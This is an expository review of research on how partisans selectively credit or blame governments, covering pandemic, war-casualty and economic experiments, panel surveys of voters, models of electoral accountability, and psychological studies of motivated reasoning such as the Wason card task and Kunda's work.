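| December 2021, Biden, 4,484 people | +14 | +13 | +3 | −4 | 7 |

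In all three experiments, Republicans and Democrats changed their view of the country's performance by about the same amount, but changed their view of the president's responsibility for it in opposite directions. After good news, Republicans held Trump more responsible and Democrats held him less responsible. When Joe Biden was president, Democrats held him more responsible after good news and Republicans less, which is strong evidence that the pattern isn't limited to one party.

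The effect was less than half as large under Biden. Graham and Singh suggest that the news had become less persuasive because Americans already knew so much about the pandemic by the end of 2021, and that a smaller change in how people viewed performance should produce a smaller change in how they viewed responsibility. This explains only part of the drop, because the effect on perceived performance fell by about a fifth between the second and third experiments, while selective attribution fell by more than half. Perhaps Biden was a less natural person to credit or blame for a pandemic that had started before he took office.

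The first experiment also included an open question about who was responsible. Democrats were about 10 percentage points less likely to name Trump after good news than after bad news, while Republicans named him about equally often either way. This difference between the parties fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.08). The result is weaker support for spontaneous selective attribution than Bisgaard reported.

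### Covid-19 in Britain

The effect was harder to find in British politics because both main parties supported the lockdowns and the vaccination programme. Snow and Evans (2024), in *Partisanship in a Pandemic*, surveyed 6,884 people in England and Wales in May 2021, when the Conservatives were in government. They objected to earlier experiments that used invented expert opinions, since voters may not treat these like real news, and used two true texts instead. One said that before the vaccine Britain had had one of the highest death tolls per head in the world, with over 125,000 dead. The other said that well over half of adults had received a first dose and that the vaccination rate was among the world's best. A control group read neither.

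People noticed both reminders. The share who thought the country had dealt with the pandemic badly was 43 per cent after the death toll reminder, 35 per cent in the control group and 26 per cent after the vaccine reminder.

Only the death toll reminder produced selective attribution. After reading it, Conservative supporters held the government less responsible for the country's overall experience of the pandemic, and their response differed significantly from that of opposition supporters. The vaccine reminder didn't change views of responsibility, but it raised opposition supporters' opinion of the country's performance more than it did Conservatives'. Snow and Evans take this to mean that Conservatives already had the vaccines in mind when they judged the government, while opposition supporters didn't think of them until reminded.

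The researchers suggest that partisans need only one way to avoid the implications of an unwelcome fact. Opposition supporters who heard about the vaccines raised their opinion of the country's performance, whereas Conservatives who heard about the deaths accepted them but changed their view of who was responsible. The researchers caution that this pattern may be peculiar to Britain in 2021. In their wider survey data, which didn't depend on a reminder, Conservative supporters assigned the government less responsibility for the death toll than opposition supporters did, and more for the speed of the vaccine rollout.

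The stronger effect for bad news matches the British figures from 2009 but not the results of Blanco and colleagues, whose participants clearly favoured their own side when an imaginary country improved, while the evidence that they did so when it got worse was doubtful. The American pandemic experiments can't show whether good or bad news had the stronger effect, because they compared the two without including a group that read neither.

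People's memory of the agreed outcome can also change. Some of Snow and Evans's respondents had rated the government's handling of the pandemic in June 2020, during the first wave. When asked in May 2021 to recall how well it had done a year earlier, they relied more on their current view of the country's performance than on their original rating (the regression coefficients were 0.50 and 0.35). Conservatives relied on their current view even more. The vaccine reminder also made opposition supporters more favourable about the government's record in spring 2020, before any vaccine was available. Some of this may be reasonable hindsight, since a successful rollout suggests earlier preparation.

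### Who delivers the news

In *Listening to the Government*, Hobolt, Tilley and Wittrock (2011) tested whether the source of information matters. In summer 2009, 222 people in an Oxford laboratory read two realistic news articles, one on the economy and one on healthcare. The articles were either both positive or both negative, and quoted either a British minister or a European commissioner. Participants then rated the responsibility of the British government and the European Union from 0 to 10.

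When the economic news came from the British government, its strong opponents gave it 6.2 points of responsibility for good news and 7.6 for bad. Its strong supporters gave it 7.1 for good news and 5.3 for bad. Selective attribution was therefore 3.2 points, or about a third of the scale. That is four times the economic figure from the 2009 surveys, but it compares people near the extremes of opinion, while the surveys averaged over everyone with a party. The American data show a similar difference between typical partisans and people at the extremes. Selective attribution was about 24 per cent of the scale between someone who thought Trump never performed well and someone who thought he always did.

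The same news had no detectable effect on how people assigned responsibility when it came from a European official, whether or not they liked the EU. Hobolt and colleagues think voters find an elected minister more believable than an unelected commissioner because voters can punish the minister for lying, but accept that people may simply have thought the minister knew more about Britain. The evidence for a difference between the two sources is not overwhelming. Only about 100 people read the news from each source, and the gap between the two estimates is about twice its standard error for the economy and less than that for healthcare.

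### The same attack by Russian or Ukrainian soldiers

All of these experiments concern governments, whose influence on the outcome is uncertain. Toshkov and Mazepus (2026), in *Motivated causal judgments and responsibility for civilian casualties in military conflicts*, studied an event with a much clearer physical cause. In July 2022, five months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they showed 1,200 Polish adults a short story in which soldiers fire a rocket that kills civilians. The Polish public overwhelmingly supported Ukraine. Half the stories had Russian attackers and Ukrainian defenders, and the other half reversed the nationalities.

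The stories also came in three forms. In the first, the attackers hit the civilians by accident and the defending soldiers play no part. In the second, the defenders move into a building where civilians are sheltering, and the attackers hit it. In the third, the civilians move into a building where the defenders already are, and the defenders fail to leave before the rocket arrives. Each respondent read one story and rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that each side had caused the deaths and that each side was responsible for them.

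Respondents held soldiers on both sides much more responsible if they were Russian. They gave attackers an average responsibility rating of 6.15 when they were Russian and 4.74 when they were Ukrainian, a gap of 0.83 standard deviations. They gave defenders an average of 4.71 if they were Russian and 2.75 if they were Ukrainian, so they held the Russian soldiers under attack about as responsible as the Ukrainian soldiers who had fired the rocket. Even in the simplest story, where the defenders did nothing, Russian defenders averaged 4.65, above the midpoint of the scale.

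The soldiers' actions mattered much less. People's judgments of the attackers did not differ significantly across the three stories. Defenders who moved in among civilians were rated 0.56 points more responsible than defenders who did nothing, compared with a gap of nearly 2 points between Russian and Ukrainian defenders. Research on how people choose among several causes had led Toshkov and Mazepus to expect the most bias in the complicated stories, where the right answer is least clear, but they didn't find this. Respondents rated Ukrainian defenders more responsible when they failed to move away from civilians than when they weren't involved, but didn't do the same for Russian defenders, perhaps because they held the side they favoured to a higher standard.

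To check that the stories could influence people's judgments, the researchers ran a separate experiment in Poland at the end of 2024 with no nationalities in the text. In that experiment, the causal structure mostly affected judgments as predicted. Participants attributed more causation to Russian attackers, and less to Ukrainian attackers, than to attackers whose nationality was not given, which suggests both hostility towards Russia and favour towards Ukraine. The two experiments were more than two years apart, so changes in opinion about the war may explain some of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain all of an effect this large.

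Whether respondents were biased is less clear. Toshkov and Mazepus point out that Poles already blamed Russia for the invasion, and that applying this view to a new story needn't be irrational. The stories didn't say where the attack happened or whose civilians died, so many readers probably pictured a Ukrainian town. A Russian unit defending a building there would be part of an invading army. Respondents who reasoned that the civilians would have been safe without the invasion had good grounds for saying that the Russian defenders helped to cause the deaths. This argument is weaker as an explanation of why respondents judged Russian and Ukrainian attackers differently in the simplest story, since both fired the same rocket by accident.

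### When uneven blame is reasonable

The same objection applies to every experiment on credit and blame. People who trust the government can reasonably attribute its failures to outside causes, and people who distrust it can reasonably do the same with its successes.

The argument is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a supporter thinks it equally likely that the government or outside events decided how the economy did. If outside events decided it, good and bad results are equally likely. If the government decided it, she expects a good result 80 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the government was responsible:

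After good news: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 62 per cent

After bad news: (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 29 per cent

An opponent who expects a good result only 20 per cent of the time gets the same two figures the other way round, 29 per cent after good news and 62 per cent after bad. Selective attribution in this example is 66 points out of 100, far more than any of the political experiments found, and both voters have reasoned perfectly. A much smaller difference in trust would be enough to match the real results. If supporters expected the government to produce good results 57 per cent of the time and opponents expected 43 per cent, the figure would be 14 points, about the same as in the two pandemic experiments under Trump. (This treats a responsibility rating as if it were a probability, which is a loose comparison.)

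Graham and Singh were the first to test this explanation against a partisan motive. In their second and third experiments, they asked people how competent they thought the president was, for example whether he made the government better or worse at solving problems. They also measured party identity with statements such as "Being a Democrat is important to me." When both measures were in the analysis, belief in the president's competence predicted selective attribution of responsibility under both Trump and Biden. The effect of party identity was about a fifth as large and could have been due to chance. Within each party, people with stronger views about the president's competence were also more selective, but people who identified more strongly with the party were not.

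This is the best evidence that selective attribution comes largely from what people expect, but it depends on how well the competence questions measure expectations. One question asked whether Biden or Trump was more competent, and many people would have answered with whoever they wanted to win. One of the experiments asked it a week before the 2020 election. Someone who loathes Trump without feeling much attached to the Democrats also has a motive to blame him, and that motive would show up in the competence score but not in the identity score. Graham and Singh accept that motivated reasoning may have shaped the competence beliefs, and Snow and Evans make the same point about British voters.

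Further evidence comes from voters whose loyalties and expectations conflict. Graham and Singh point to American data from 1998, when the economy was strong and 67 per cent of Republicans approved of how Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was handling it. Republicans who thought the economy was doing well held Clinton no less responsible for it, and if anything more. If party loyalty had driven their answers, they should have held him less responsible. In Bisgaard's Danish experiments, supporters of left-wing parties outside the governing centre-left coalition credited and blamed the government much as its own supporters did. The same pattern appeared on the right after a centre-right government took over. These voters had no party in office to defend, but they may still have wanted a government that shared their views to succeed. The Danish results therefore count against party loyalty as an explanation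 more than against motives in general.

Graham and Singh also tried to strengthen respondents' wish to be accurate. In the Biden experiment, they asked half the respondents to consider the questions even-handedly and warned them before they read anything that they would have to justify their answers. This should have reduced selective attribution if a partisan motive were responsible. The estimated change was 0.000 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.022. Selective attribution was only 0.068 without the warning, so the result rules out its complete removal, but a reduction by half is within the margin of error. It is also uncertain how seriously online workers took the prospect of having to justify their answers in a survey.

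### Telling people who was in charge

Telling people about officials' jobs worked better than asking them to be fair. In the Katrina experiment, Malhotra and Kuo found that people who learned what the seven officials did made more principled judgments, assigning blame more in line with each official's responsibilities. Malhotra also reported in 2008 that Democrats and Republicans changed their blame in the same direction when they learned the job titles. The titles could have moved them in opposite directions, because the parties disagree about how much power the federal government should have compared with the states, and a title shows which of the two an official works for.

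In their study of blame for the 11 September attacks, Healy and colleagues found that partisan bias was strongest for the officials whose jobs were relevant to the attacks. Knowing officials' duties may stop people from blaming uninvolved officials, but when an official could plausibly be responsible, partisanship affects how much people blame him. Kunda's account predicts something similar, because partisans need a reason that would convince other people, and an official's duties can provide one.

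Voters also know more about who does what than their partisanship might suggest. In the Oxford laboratory, participants rated the British government's responsibility at 8.5 out of 10 for healthcare and 6.8 for the economy, and the EU's at 3.5 and 4.6. That ordering is about right, because Britain ran its own health service while the EU had a larger say in trade and economic policy. This knowledge didn't stop the same people from assigning responsibility selectively after reading the government's news.

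Correcting people's view of who is responsible for an outcome may not change how they judge the government. Snow and Evans cite an experiment by Yeandle and Maxia (2023) that emphasised the National Health Service's part in the British vaccination programme. Respondents then held the government less responsible for the programme, but their approval of the government stayed the same.

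## Surveys that follow voters over time

An experiment on credit and blame usually lasts a few minutes, but voters judge real governments on years of news, conversation and experience. Surveys that ask the same voters the same questions through a war, a recession or a change of president can show how people divide credit and blame, and whether those who blame a government later vote against it.

Researchers who survey voters over time do not control what those voters see. Labour and Conservative voters read different newspapers and live in different places, so they may disagree about the economy because they have seen different parts of it. *Perceiving the Unobservable* (Bisgaard, 2016) describes a study in which Bisgaard and two colleagues linked the survey answers of 6,101 Danes to official records of their neighbours. The share of unemployed people living within about 250 metres of someone's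 home predicted how that person rated the national economy, but unemployment over a wider area did not.

Voters also hear politicians interpret events. Denmark's centre-right government played down its budget deficit until May 2010, when it proposed spending cuts and began to call the deficit a serious problem. A panel survey, which questions the same people repeatedly, was under way at the time. Supporters of the governing parties had been less worried about the deficit than opposition supporters, but they became more worried after the government changed its message, and the gap disappeared. Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus then randomly assigned 417 people to see different party messages, and again people followed their own party. So when partisans change their minds during a real event, it is hard to tell whether they responded to the event or to their party's account of it.

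When a survey questions new people each month, voters leaving a party can look like loyal voters making excuses for it. Suppose 100 people support the governing party, and 40 of them blame it for a recession. If 20 of those 40 stop supporting the party, only 20 of its remaining 80 supporters blame it. The share has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent, although nobody has changed their mind about who was responsible. Researchers using a panel can avoid this mistake by grouping people by the party they supported before the recession.

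### The Iraq war

Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, used panel surveys to follow opinion on the Iraq war as conditions there changed. They asked people separately what they believed the facts were, how they interpreted those facts, and what they thought of the way the war was being handled. For example, two people may both know how many American soldiers have died but disagree about whether the number is high for a war of that size, or whether it means the strategy is failing.

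Most respondents held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts but interpreted them differently by party, in predictable ways. Their opinions about the handling of the war depended on these interpretations, not on their factual beliefs. Partisans in the table experiments often got the numbers wrong, but those numbers took some arithmetic to understand, while anyone who follows the news can learn a death toll.

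Better-informed respondents were more effective at using interpretations to support the views they already held, much like the politically interested people in Tilley and Hobolt's experiments. But it is uncertain whether interpretations shape opinions or the reverse, since someone may call a war's losses small because he approves of the war.

### Britain's financial crisis

Labour had governed Britain for ten years when the financial crisis led to a run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007. Its supporters soon had to explain a severe recession under their own party. Bisgaard studied their reaction in a 2015 paper, using a survey that questioned mostly different people each month from 2004 to 2010. Nearly 33,000 people said how the economy had changed over the previous year, and about 18,500 said what affected it most.

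Before the crisis, Labour supporters were more positive about the economy than Conservatives. As the economy collapsed, both groups became so pessimistic that the difference between them vanished. Over the same period they moved apart on responsibility, as Conservatives became more likely, and Labour supporters less likely, to say that the British government affected the economy most. Bisgaard calls this pattern "hydraulic" because partisan bias shifts to the question of who is responsible when partisans can no longer disagree about the facts. He later found the same pattern in his Danish and American experiments.

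Voters may have agreed about the economy less than their ratings suggest because, as in Tilley and Hobolt's surveys, ratings near the bottom of the scale had little room to differ. Disillusioned voters leaving Labour could also have produced the disagreement about responsibility, but Bisgaard checked his assumptions against a separate panel that questioned the same people up to nine times.

Labour supporters may also have been right. The crisis was international, so a fair-minded person might well have become less likely to name the British government as the main influence on the economy. A Conservative could reply that British ministers had regulated the banks badly. Each side came to favour the argument that suited its party, but the survey can't show whether they did so out of loyalty or because they had trusted the government to different degrees from the start.

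Bisgaard points out that if voters accept bad news and then find someone else to blame for it, worse news may make them more partisan about blame. He suggests testing this by giving people progressively stronger evidence that the economy is doing badly.

### Credit, blame and votes in Britain and Ireland

Voters also judge schools, hospitals and crime in ordinary years, outside financial crises. *The Attribution of Credit and Blame to Governments* (Marsh and Tilley, 2009) uses two panels of voters. The British panel began with 3,615 people and ran from the 1997 election to the 2001 election. The Irish panel began with 2,663 and ran from 2002 to 2007. Irish voters thought well of the economy in 2002, turned very negative after that year's election as growth slowed and the government made cuts, and became much more positive when growth picked up.

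Marsh and Tilley counted only people with a definite attachment to a party as partisans, which meant 57 per cent of the British sample and about a quarter of Irish voters. They treated each person's party as fixed throughout, and got broadly similar results when they used the party a person had supported a year earlier. In both countries, partisans did not blame the party they favoured for policy failures or credit parties they disliked for policy successes.

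Econlib's *Blameworthy* reports that in Britain in 2001, Labour supporters gave the Labour government credit if they thought conditions were good but little blame if they thought conditions were bad. Conservatives and independents did the reverse. The Irish results looked the same. *Blameworthy* argues that if voters were rational, party would not affect the link between how they rate conditions and whether they hold the government responsible. That standard is too strict, because people who trust a government have some reason to attribute its failures to bad luck.

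Independents had no party to defend, so if they too blamed the government readily and credited it reluctantly, party loyalty can't be the whole reason Conservatives did so. Perhaps most people blame governments for failure more readily than they credit them for success, and a government's own supporters are the exception. However, some independents in these surveys leaned weakly towards a party, since Marsh and Tilley counted only the more committed as partisans.

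Marsh and Tilley also used these panels to test whether attributions affect votes. People's views of how things had changed had much more effect on how they intended to vote if they held the government responsible. This was true in several policy areas and in both countries, even after accounting for existing party loyalties. Attributions helped to explain why some voters abandoned Labour between 1997 and 2001, and the Irish governing coalition between 2002 and 2007. Selective attribution therefore matters for elections, because a supporter who accepts that hospitals have got worse but doesn't blame the government has little reason to vote against it. However, many voters did hold governments responsible and acted on it.

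### Credit for American presidents

The American political scientist Sean Freeder thinks that the link between the economy and presidential elections has weakened a great deal. He described his research before the 2020 election on *The Science of Politics*, the Niskanen Center podcast that Grossmann presents. Freeder compared changes in real disposable income (income after tax and inflation) with the president's party's share of the vote since the 1940s. The relationship weakened between 1940 and 1960, as memories of the Depression faded, and again between about 1985 and 2005, as the parties became more polarised. In the data from 1990 onwards, the correlation was close to zero.

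Freeder doubts that the true effect is that small. Only seven presidential elections had taken place since 1990, so he had only seven national income figures to compare with the votes, however many counties he included. He still found the decline after making many changes to his method. It was steepest in counties that always vote for the same party and among people who strongly dislike the other party.

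Freeder thinks partisans protect their party in two ways, depending on how clear the evidence is. In 1988 the economy was fairly good, but people could plausibly call it bad. Most Democrats who wanted to deny the Republican administration credit said the economy was doing poorly, and few argued about who deserved the credit. In 1992 the economy was harder to defend, and few Republicans claimed it was doing well. Instead, they said its condition wasn't President George H. W. Bush's fault. That fits the British experience after 2007. But Freeder compared Democrats in one year with Republicans in another, so some of the contrast may come from differences between the parties. The main American election survey had asked about credit and blame in only four election years, too few to show whether selective attribution has grown.

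Freeder also ran two experiments. In one, participants saw evidence that either Democrats or Republicans had managed the economy better in recent decades. Real figures can be chosen to support either claim. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the difference was due to luck or skill. They tended to attribute their own party's success to skill and the other party's to luck, much as Pettigrew's theory of group attribution predicts.

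In the other experiment, participants judged the economy under either Obama or Trump, soon after Trump had inherited a strong economy from Obama. Participants who rated the economy more highly gave more responsibility for it to a president of their own party and less to a president of the other party. Freeder randomly assigned the president but not participants' opinions of the economy, so the experiment can't show that a better opinion caused anyone to withhold credit.

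Freeder accepts that the link between the economy and votes could weaken without motivated reasoning, because voters may care more than they used to about other issues, such as civil rights or immigration, or may know more about what each party would do. The trend was also missing from one of his data sources, the General Social Survey, where the partisan gap in views of the economy changed little over time. That survey interviews people outside the busiest campaign season and asks mostly non-political questions, and he suspects that people answer it as consumers and think less about their party.

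### When the presidency changes hands

When one party governs for years, its supporters may think well of the economy because they have benefited from it or because they were already optimists. A change of president lets researchers compare the same people under both parties. Ang, Reeves and colleagues did this in *Partisanship, Economic Assessments, and Presidential Accountability* (2022), using eight rounds of a panel survey between September 2016 and January 2018. They had recorded each person's party in May 2016. Trump's victory surprised most people, so few would have adjusted their answers in advance.

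Respondents rated current economic conditions in their own household and in the country as excellent, good, only fair or poor. Most changed their answers very little. Over 16 months, 43 per cent gave the same answer about their household every time, and 28 per cent did so about the country. Presidential approval shifted much more after the change of president. Of the 879 people asked whether they approved of the president in both October 2016 and April 2017, 80 per cent moved at least two steps on a four-step scale.

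Economic ratings did shift along party lines, though. The table shows how much more strong Republicans' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, had risen since just before the election than strong Democrats' had. Each figure is the published regression coefficient multiplied by four, the distance between a strong Democrat and a strong Republican on the survey's party scale.

| Survey round | Own household | National economy |
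|---|---|---|
| November 2016, after the election | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.10 |
| January 2017, before the inauguration | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.18 |
| April 2017 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| July 2017 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| October 2017 | 0.26 | 0.80 |
| January 2018 | 0.38 | 1.08 |

Ang and colleagues call the effect of partisanship small. Their main estimate is that changing from a strong opponent of the president's party to a strong supporter raises someone's rating of the national economy by 0.34 points, about a tenth of the scale. That fairly describes how much a typical strong partisan moved, but Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions, so the gap between them changed by more. By January 2018 it had changed by over a third of the scale. The estimates for that month imply that strong Republicans' ratings had risen by about 0.9 points and strong Democrats' had fallen by about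 0.2. Ratings by people without a party had risen by about 0.3 while the economy was improving.

The gradual change is evidence against the idea that people rate the economy only by whether their party holds the presidency. If they did, most of the change should have come at the election or the inauguration. Ang and colleagues suggest that people may have become more partisan in their answers once the new president's honeymoon ended. They also found no sign that the economy had improved more in Republican areas than in Democratic ones. The later estimates are less certain than the early ones because more had changed by then besides the president.

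The results were similar for the change from George W. Bush to Obama, with modest shifts that grew over time. After 2016, Republicans' ratings of the national economy responded about twice as strongly to the change of president as Democrats' did. In WashU's *Partisanship, the economy and presidential accountability*, Reeves said this might have been because they were Republicans or because their party had just won, and that the two explanations are hard to separate.

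Robert Griffin of the Voter Study Group, which has run its own panel since 2011, gives more weight to shifts in how people rate their personal finances. In the same interview with Grossmann, he said that after the 2016 election Republicans and Democrats reversed their assessments of their own finances as well as the country's economy. The two panels may not conflict much, since Ang and colleagues also found a small change in household ratings. Griffin and John Sides tried to reduce the effect of partisanship on people's answers by asking about events, such as losing a job or having trouble paying a credit card bill. Republicans who had experienced a lot of financial distress were less likely to approve of Trump than those who had experienced little, and the difference was larger among independents. Their own experience seems to have lowered their approval of a president whom many of them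 had favoured.

After the presidency changed hands following the 2024 election, Democrats became much more negative about the economy and Republicans much more positive. A researcher quoted by PsyPost described the shifts after earlier elections as smaller. Changes in the economy itself can't explain both shifts, although researchers disagree about how many of the answers were sincere. These ratings of the economy don't directly measure credit or blame, but someone who thinks the economy has improved since her party took over can credit the party with that improvement.

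### Can voters still hold governments to account?

Elections give governments a reason to perform well if voters reward good results and punish bad ones. To do this, voters need to notice how things are going, decide whether the government is responsible, and vote accordingly. Partisanship can interfere with any of these steps, and much of the disagreement about how much damage it does arises because researchers study different steps.

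Reeves told WashU that "presidential accountability is still alive", because partisans don't simply reverse their view of the economy when the presidency changes hands. His evidence is about whether voters notice how the economy is doing. Ang and colleagues recognise that the greater threat to accountability may come later, when partisans use their view of the economy to judge the president. The British surveys from the financial crisis support that concern, since voters agreed about the recession but still disagreed about who was responsible for it.

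Tromborg thinks researchers should ask whether voters hold the government more responsible for the economy than the parties that might replace it. He thinks this matters more than whether they blame the government or outside forces, because elections only let voters choose between parties. In his Danish and British surveys, independents and government supporters on average held the government more responsible than the other parties, whether they thought the economy was doing well or badly. Opposition supporters were less even-handed, and those in Britain who thought the economy had got much better held their own party more responsible for it than the government. Governments may therefore find it harder to win credit from opponents than to escape blame from supporters, which could help explain why governing parties usually lose votes over time. Tromborg did not test whether people voted in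 line with their answers, but the British and Irish panels suggest that many do.

*Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) presents a mathematical model of elections in which voters want to think well of one side. In the model, this wish leads voters with different preferences to hold different beliefs (divergence) and reduces the influence of a government's performance on what voters believe about it (desensitisation).

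Suppose supporters rate a government 8 out of 10 after a good year and 6 after a bad one, while opponents rate it 4 and 2. The two groups are 4 points apart, but both rate the government 2 points higher after a good year, so it has as much reason to perform well as it would if everyone agreed. If supporters rated it 8 after any year and opponents rated it 2, doing better would not improve its ratings. Little and colleagues conclude that when motivated reasoning harms accountability, the harm generally comes from voters responding less to performance, not from polarised beliefs. Selective attribution can make voters less responsive in this way. A Labour supporter who accepted in 2008 that the economy was collapsing, but blamed it entirely on foreign banks, had no reason to think worse of Labour.

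They also show that motivated reasoning always weakens the link between a government's performance and its share of the vote, but that this doesn't prove accountability is weaker. In an election with 100 voters who are all open to persuasion, the government might win 75 votes after a good term and 25 after a bad one. If 40 voters instead always support the government, 40 always oppose it, and the other 20 behave as before, it wins 55 votes after a good term and 45 after a bad one. Performance now changes its share by 10 points instead of 50, but the government still keeps office if it does well and loses office if it does badly.

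This weakens the case that Freeder's falling correlations show voters losing control over presidents, but only if neither side has a secure majority. If 51 of the 100 voters always supported the government, it would win whatever it did. Many American counties are close to that position, and Freeder found that the economy had almost stopped affecting their votes for president. But a president must win nationally, where the parties are more evenly matched, while a member of Congress from a safe district has less to fear from the general election.

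Little and colleagues found that their model of motivated reasoning can be translated into standard models, in which voters reason perfectly but have different preferences or information. Vote shares that fit their model therefore can't rule out the standard ones. Voters might respond weakly to a government's performance because they excuse their own side, or because they know things about the government that outweigh one bad year.

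## How people reach the conclusion they prefer

Surveys can show that partisans who accept the same bad news blame different people for it, but not how they reached that view. Psychologists and economists have proposed several explanations. People may check welcome evidence less carefully, find more fault with the methods behind unwelcome evidence, think up a cause that suits them, compare a policy with a convenient alternative, or adopt an explanation that someone else supplies. One person could do all of these in a single argument. Many of the cleanest experiments are about health, coffee or coloured symbols, so applying their results to politics takes some extrapolation.

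### Stopping early and looking again

In 1992 Peter Ditto and David Lopez reported giving students a saliva test for an enzyme deficiency. The enzyme was fictitious, and the test strip never changed colour. They told some participants that an unchanged strip was good news and others that it was bad news. Those who got bad news took longer to decide that the test was complete and were more likely to repeat it. They also thought of more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected the result.

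Everyone saw the same strip, so the difference in checking must have come from what they were told it meant. But a student who feels well has some reason to be surprised by bad news about her health, and repeating a surprising test is sensible. Ditto and Lopez showed that people check unwelcome results more than welcome ones, but a wish to be healthy may not be the only reason.

A task with a correct answer can show whether the extra checking helps. Peter Wason devised a well-known one in the 1960s. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants pick the cards they must turn over to test the rule that any card with a vowel has an even number on the back. The answer is E and 7, because only those two could break the rule. Most people pick E but miss the 7, and many add the 4, which can't break the rule because consonants may have even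 numbers too. Usually only about 20 per cent of people get it right, and paying participants does little to help.

In *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, Dawson, Gilovich and Regan gave people a reason to want a claim to be false. A questionnaire sorted 44 Cornell students into those with strong, changeable emotions and those without. The students then tested a claim about a supposed study of monks and rabbis by choosing which of four cards to turn over, each standing for one of the men. Some tested the claim that everyone in the study with changeable emotions had died early, and others the claim that everyone with steady emotions had. Among students whose own type was said to die early, 46 per cent chose the right cards, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Nearly everyone in both groups picked the obvious card, so the difference came from the card people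 usually forget, here the one for the man who had died late.

A second experiment, with 80 students, used stereotypes that the students supplied themselves. Of those testing a negative stereotype about their own group, 52 per cent solved the problem, compared with 16 per cent of everyone else. Knowing the group well was not enough to produce this advantage, because people testing a flattering stereotype about their own group did no better than outsiders. Dawson and colleagues explain the results with Gilovich's idea that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a welcome claim and "Must I believe this?" of an unwelcome one. They think the threatened students did better because doubt led them to look for an exception, which is the correct method in this task, and not because they had become better logicians.

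Thibodeau, Peebles and colleagues (2015), in *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, applied the card task to politics. Immediately before or after the 2012 US presidential election, participants tested pundits' claims, such as that the incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops. Before the vote, liberals were especially good at looking for exceptions when a claim predicted that Mitt Romney would win. The researchers call this only partial evidence of motivated reasoning. After the vote, people tried to refute claims that clashed with the actual result, whatever their own politics. This suggests that people can check a claim harder because they believe it is false, as well as because they want it to be.

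Kahan and colleagues proposed that uneven checking also explains how people interpret tables of political data. Dawson and colleagues cite other work of their own suggesting that sceptical people are better at comparing proportions instead of raw numbers, as those tables require. But Stagnaro and colleagues did not find the pattern that uneven checking should produce among numerate partisans. The evidence for uneven checking is therefore much better when information threatens a person's health or group than when it concerns political data.

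### Finding fault with the method

In Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment, 48 supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two invented studies. One compared murder rates in the same states before and after they adopted the death penalty, and the other compared murder rates in neighbouring states with and without it.

Half the participants read that the comparison over time supported deterrence and the comparison between neighbours did not, and the other half read the reverse. Both sides tended to rate a study as better conducted and more convincing when they liked its result. If participants had cared only about method, the ones who distrusted comparisons between neighbours would have distrusted them whatever they showed.

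When the students had read only a short statement of the unwelcome study's result, their opinions tended to move towards it. After they read about the procedure and the criticisms of it, their opinions tended to move back. The details gave them something to object to, which fits Kunda's view that people need a justification to keep a conclusion they want.

The experiment is weaker evidence that opinions moved further apart, because Lord, Ross and Lepper asked participants to judge how much their own views had changed. Someone who has just spent half an hour defending a position may well report a larger change than ratings taken before and after would show. The design also could not separate the effect of wanting a conclusion to be true from the effect of already believing it, since every participant did both.

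Edwards and Smith (1996) proposed that when people scrutinise an argument they disagree with, they search their memories for material that would undermine it. In two experiments, people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, produced more thoughts refuting them, and judged them weaker. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, likewise found that participants argued against claims they disliked about gun control and affirmative action and accepted the ones they liked. When participants could choose which arguments to read, they also tended to choose their own side's.

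*Science Denial Across the Political Divide*, another American experiment, shows how uneven criticism can follow a misreading. Participants interpreted a study's figures, and the researchers then told them the correct interpretation. The paper reports that liberals and conservatives alike were less willing to trust that interpretation when it conflicted with their attitudes. There is therefore direct evidence of uneven criticism on several political issues.

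Partisans can object to almost any public statistic by saying that correlation does not prove causation, but people seem to forget this when an association fits what they expect. Bleske-Rechek and colleagues (2015) gave people descriptions of experiments and surveys on questions such as whether violent video games make children aggressive. According to the summary by Stevens, Witkow and Isbell in *Improving the teaching of "correlation does not equal causation" in Introductory Psychology*, people tended to infer a cause when the relationship fitted their expectations, whether the study was an experiment or a survey.

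People can also overapply the rule that correlation does not prove causation. Stevens and colleagues asked 124 psychology students what they could conclude from a survey that found a correlation between mood and social media use. Only 6 per cent said that one caused the other, but 31 per cent said that no causal relationship was possible, which is also wrong. Someone prone to both errors could easily forget the rule when growth follows his party's tax cut and overapply it when growth follows the other party's spending. However, these studies did not involve politics, and none tested whether people switch between the two errors in this way.

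### Thinking up a cause

People can invent explanations themselves instead of weighing evidence that someone else provides. In 1987 Kunda published four studies of how people make up and judge theories about causes. In one, students read about the background of a person whose marriage had either lasted or ended in divorce, and judged how each detail had contributed. They tended to think that features they shared with the person were good for a marriage. People can find a reason to favour almost any feature. For example, someone could say that his mother's job taught him independence, or that having her at home gave him security.

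Kunda also asked students to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of coffee were less convinced than women who drank little, while among men, heavy and light drinkers were about equally convinced. Heavy coffee drinkers might know more about caffeine, or have learned from experience that it does them no harm, but that should apply to men as well. Only the women had a reason to want the article to be wrong. Among women, the difference appeared only when the disease described in the article sounded serious.

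People may judge whether a policy works partly by whether they think it is right. Whether it is right to execute murderers is a separate question from whether doing so prevents murder. But in 2013 Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto argued that people find it uncomfortable to think a policy is wrong but works, and adjust their view of the facts to avoid this. They found that the more people thought an act was wrong in itself, the less likely they were to think it had good effects and the more likely they were to think it had bad ones. This held for imaginary dilemmas and for real issues such as capital punishment and the harsh interrogation of suspects.

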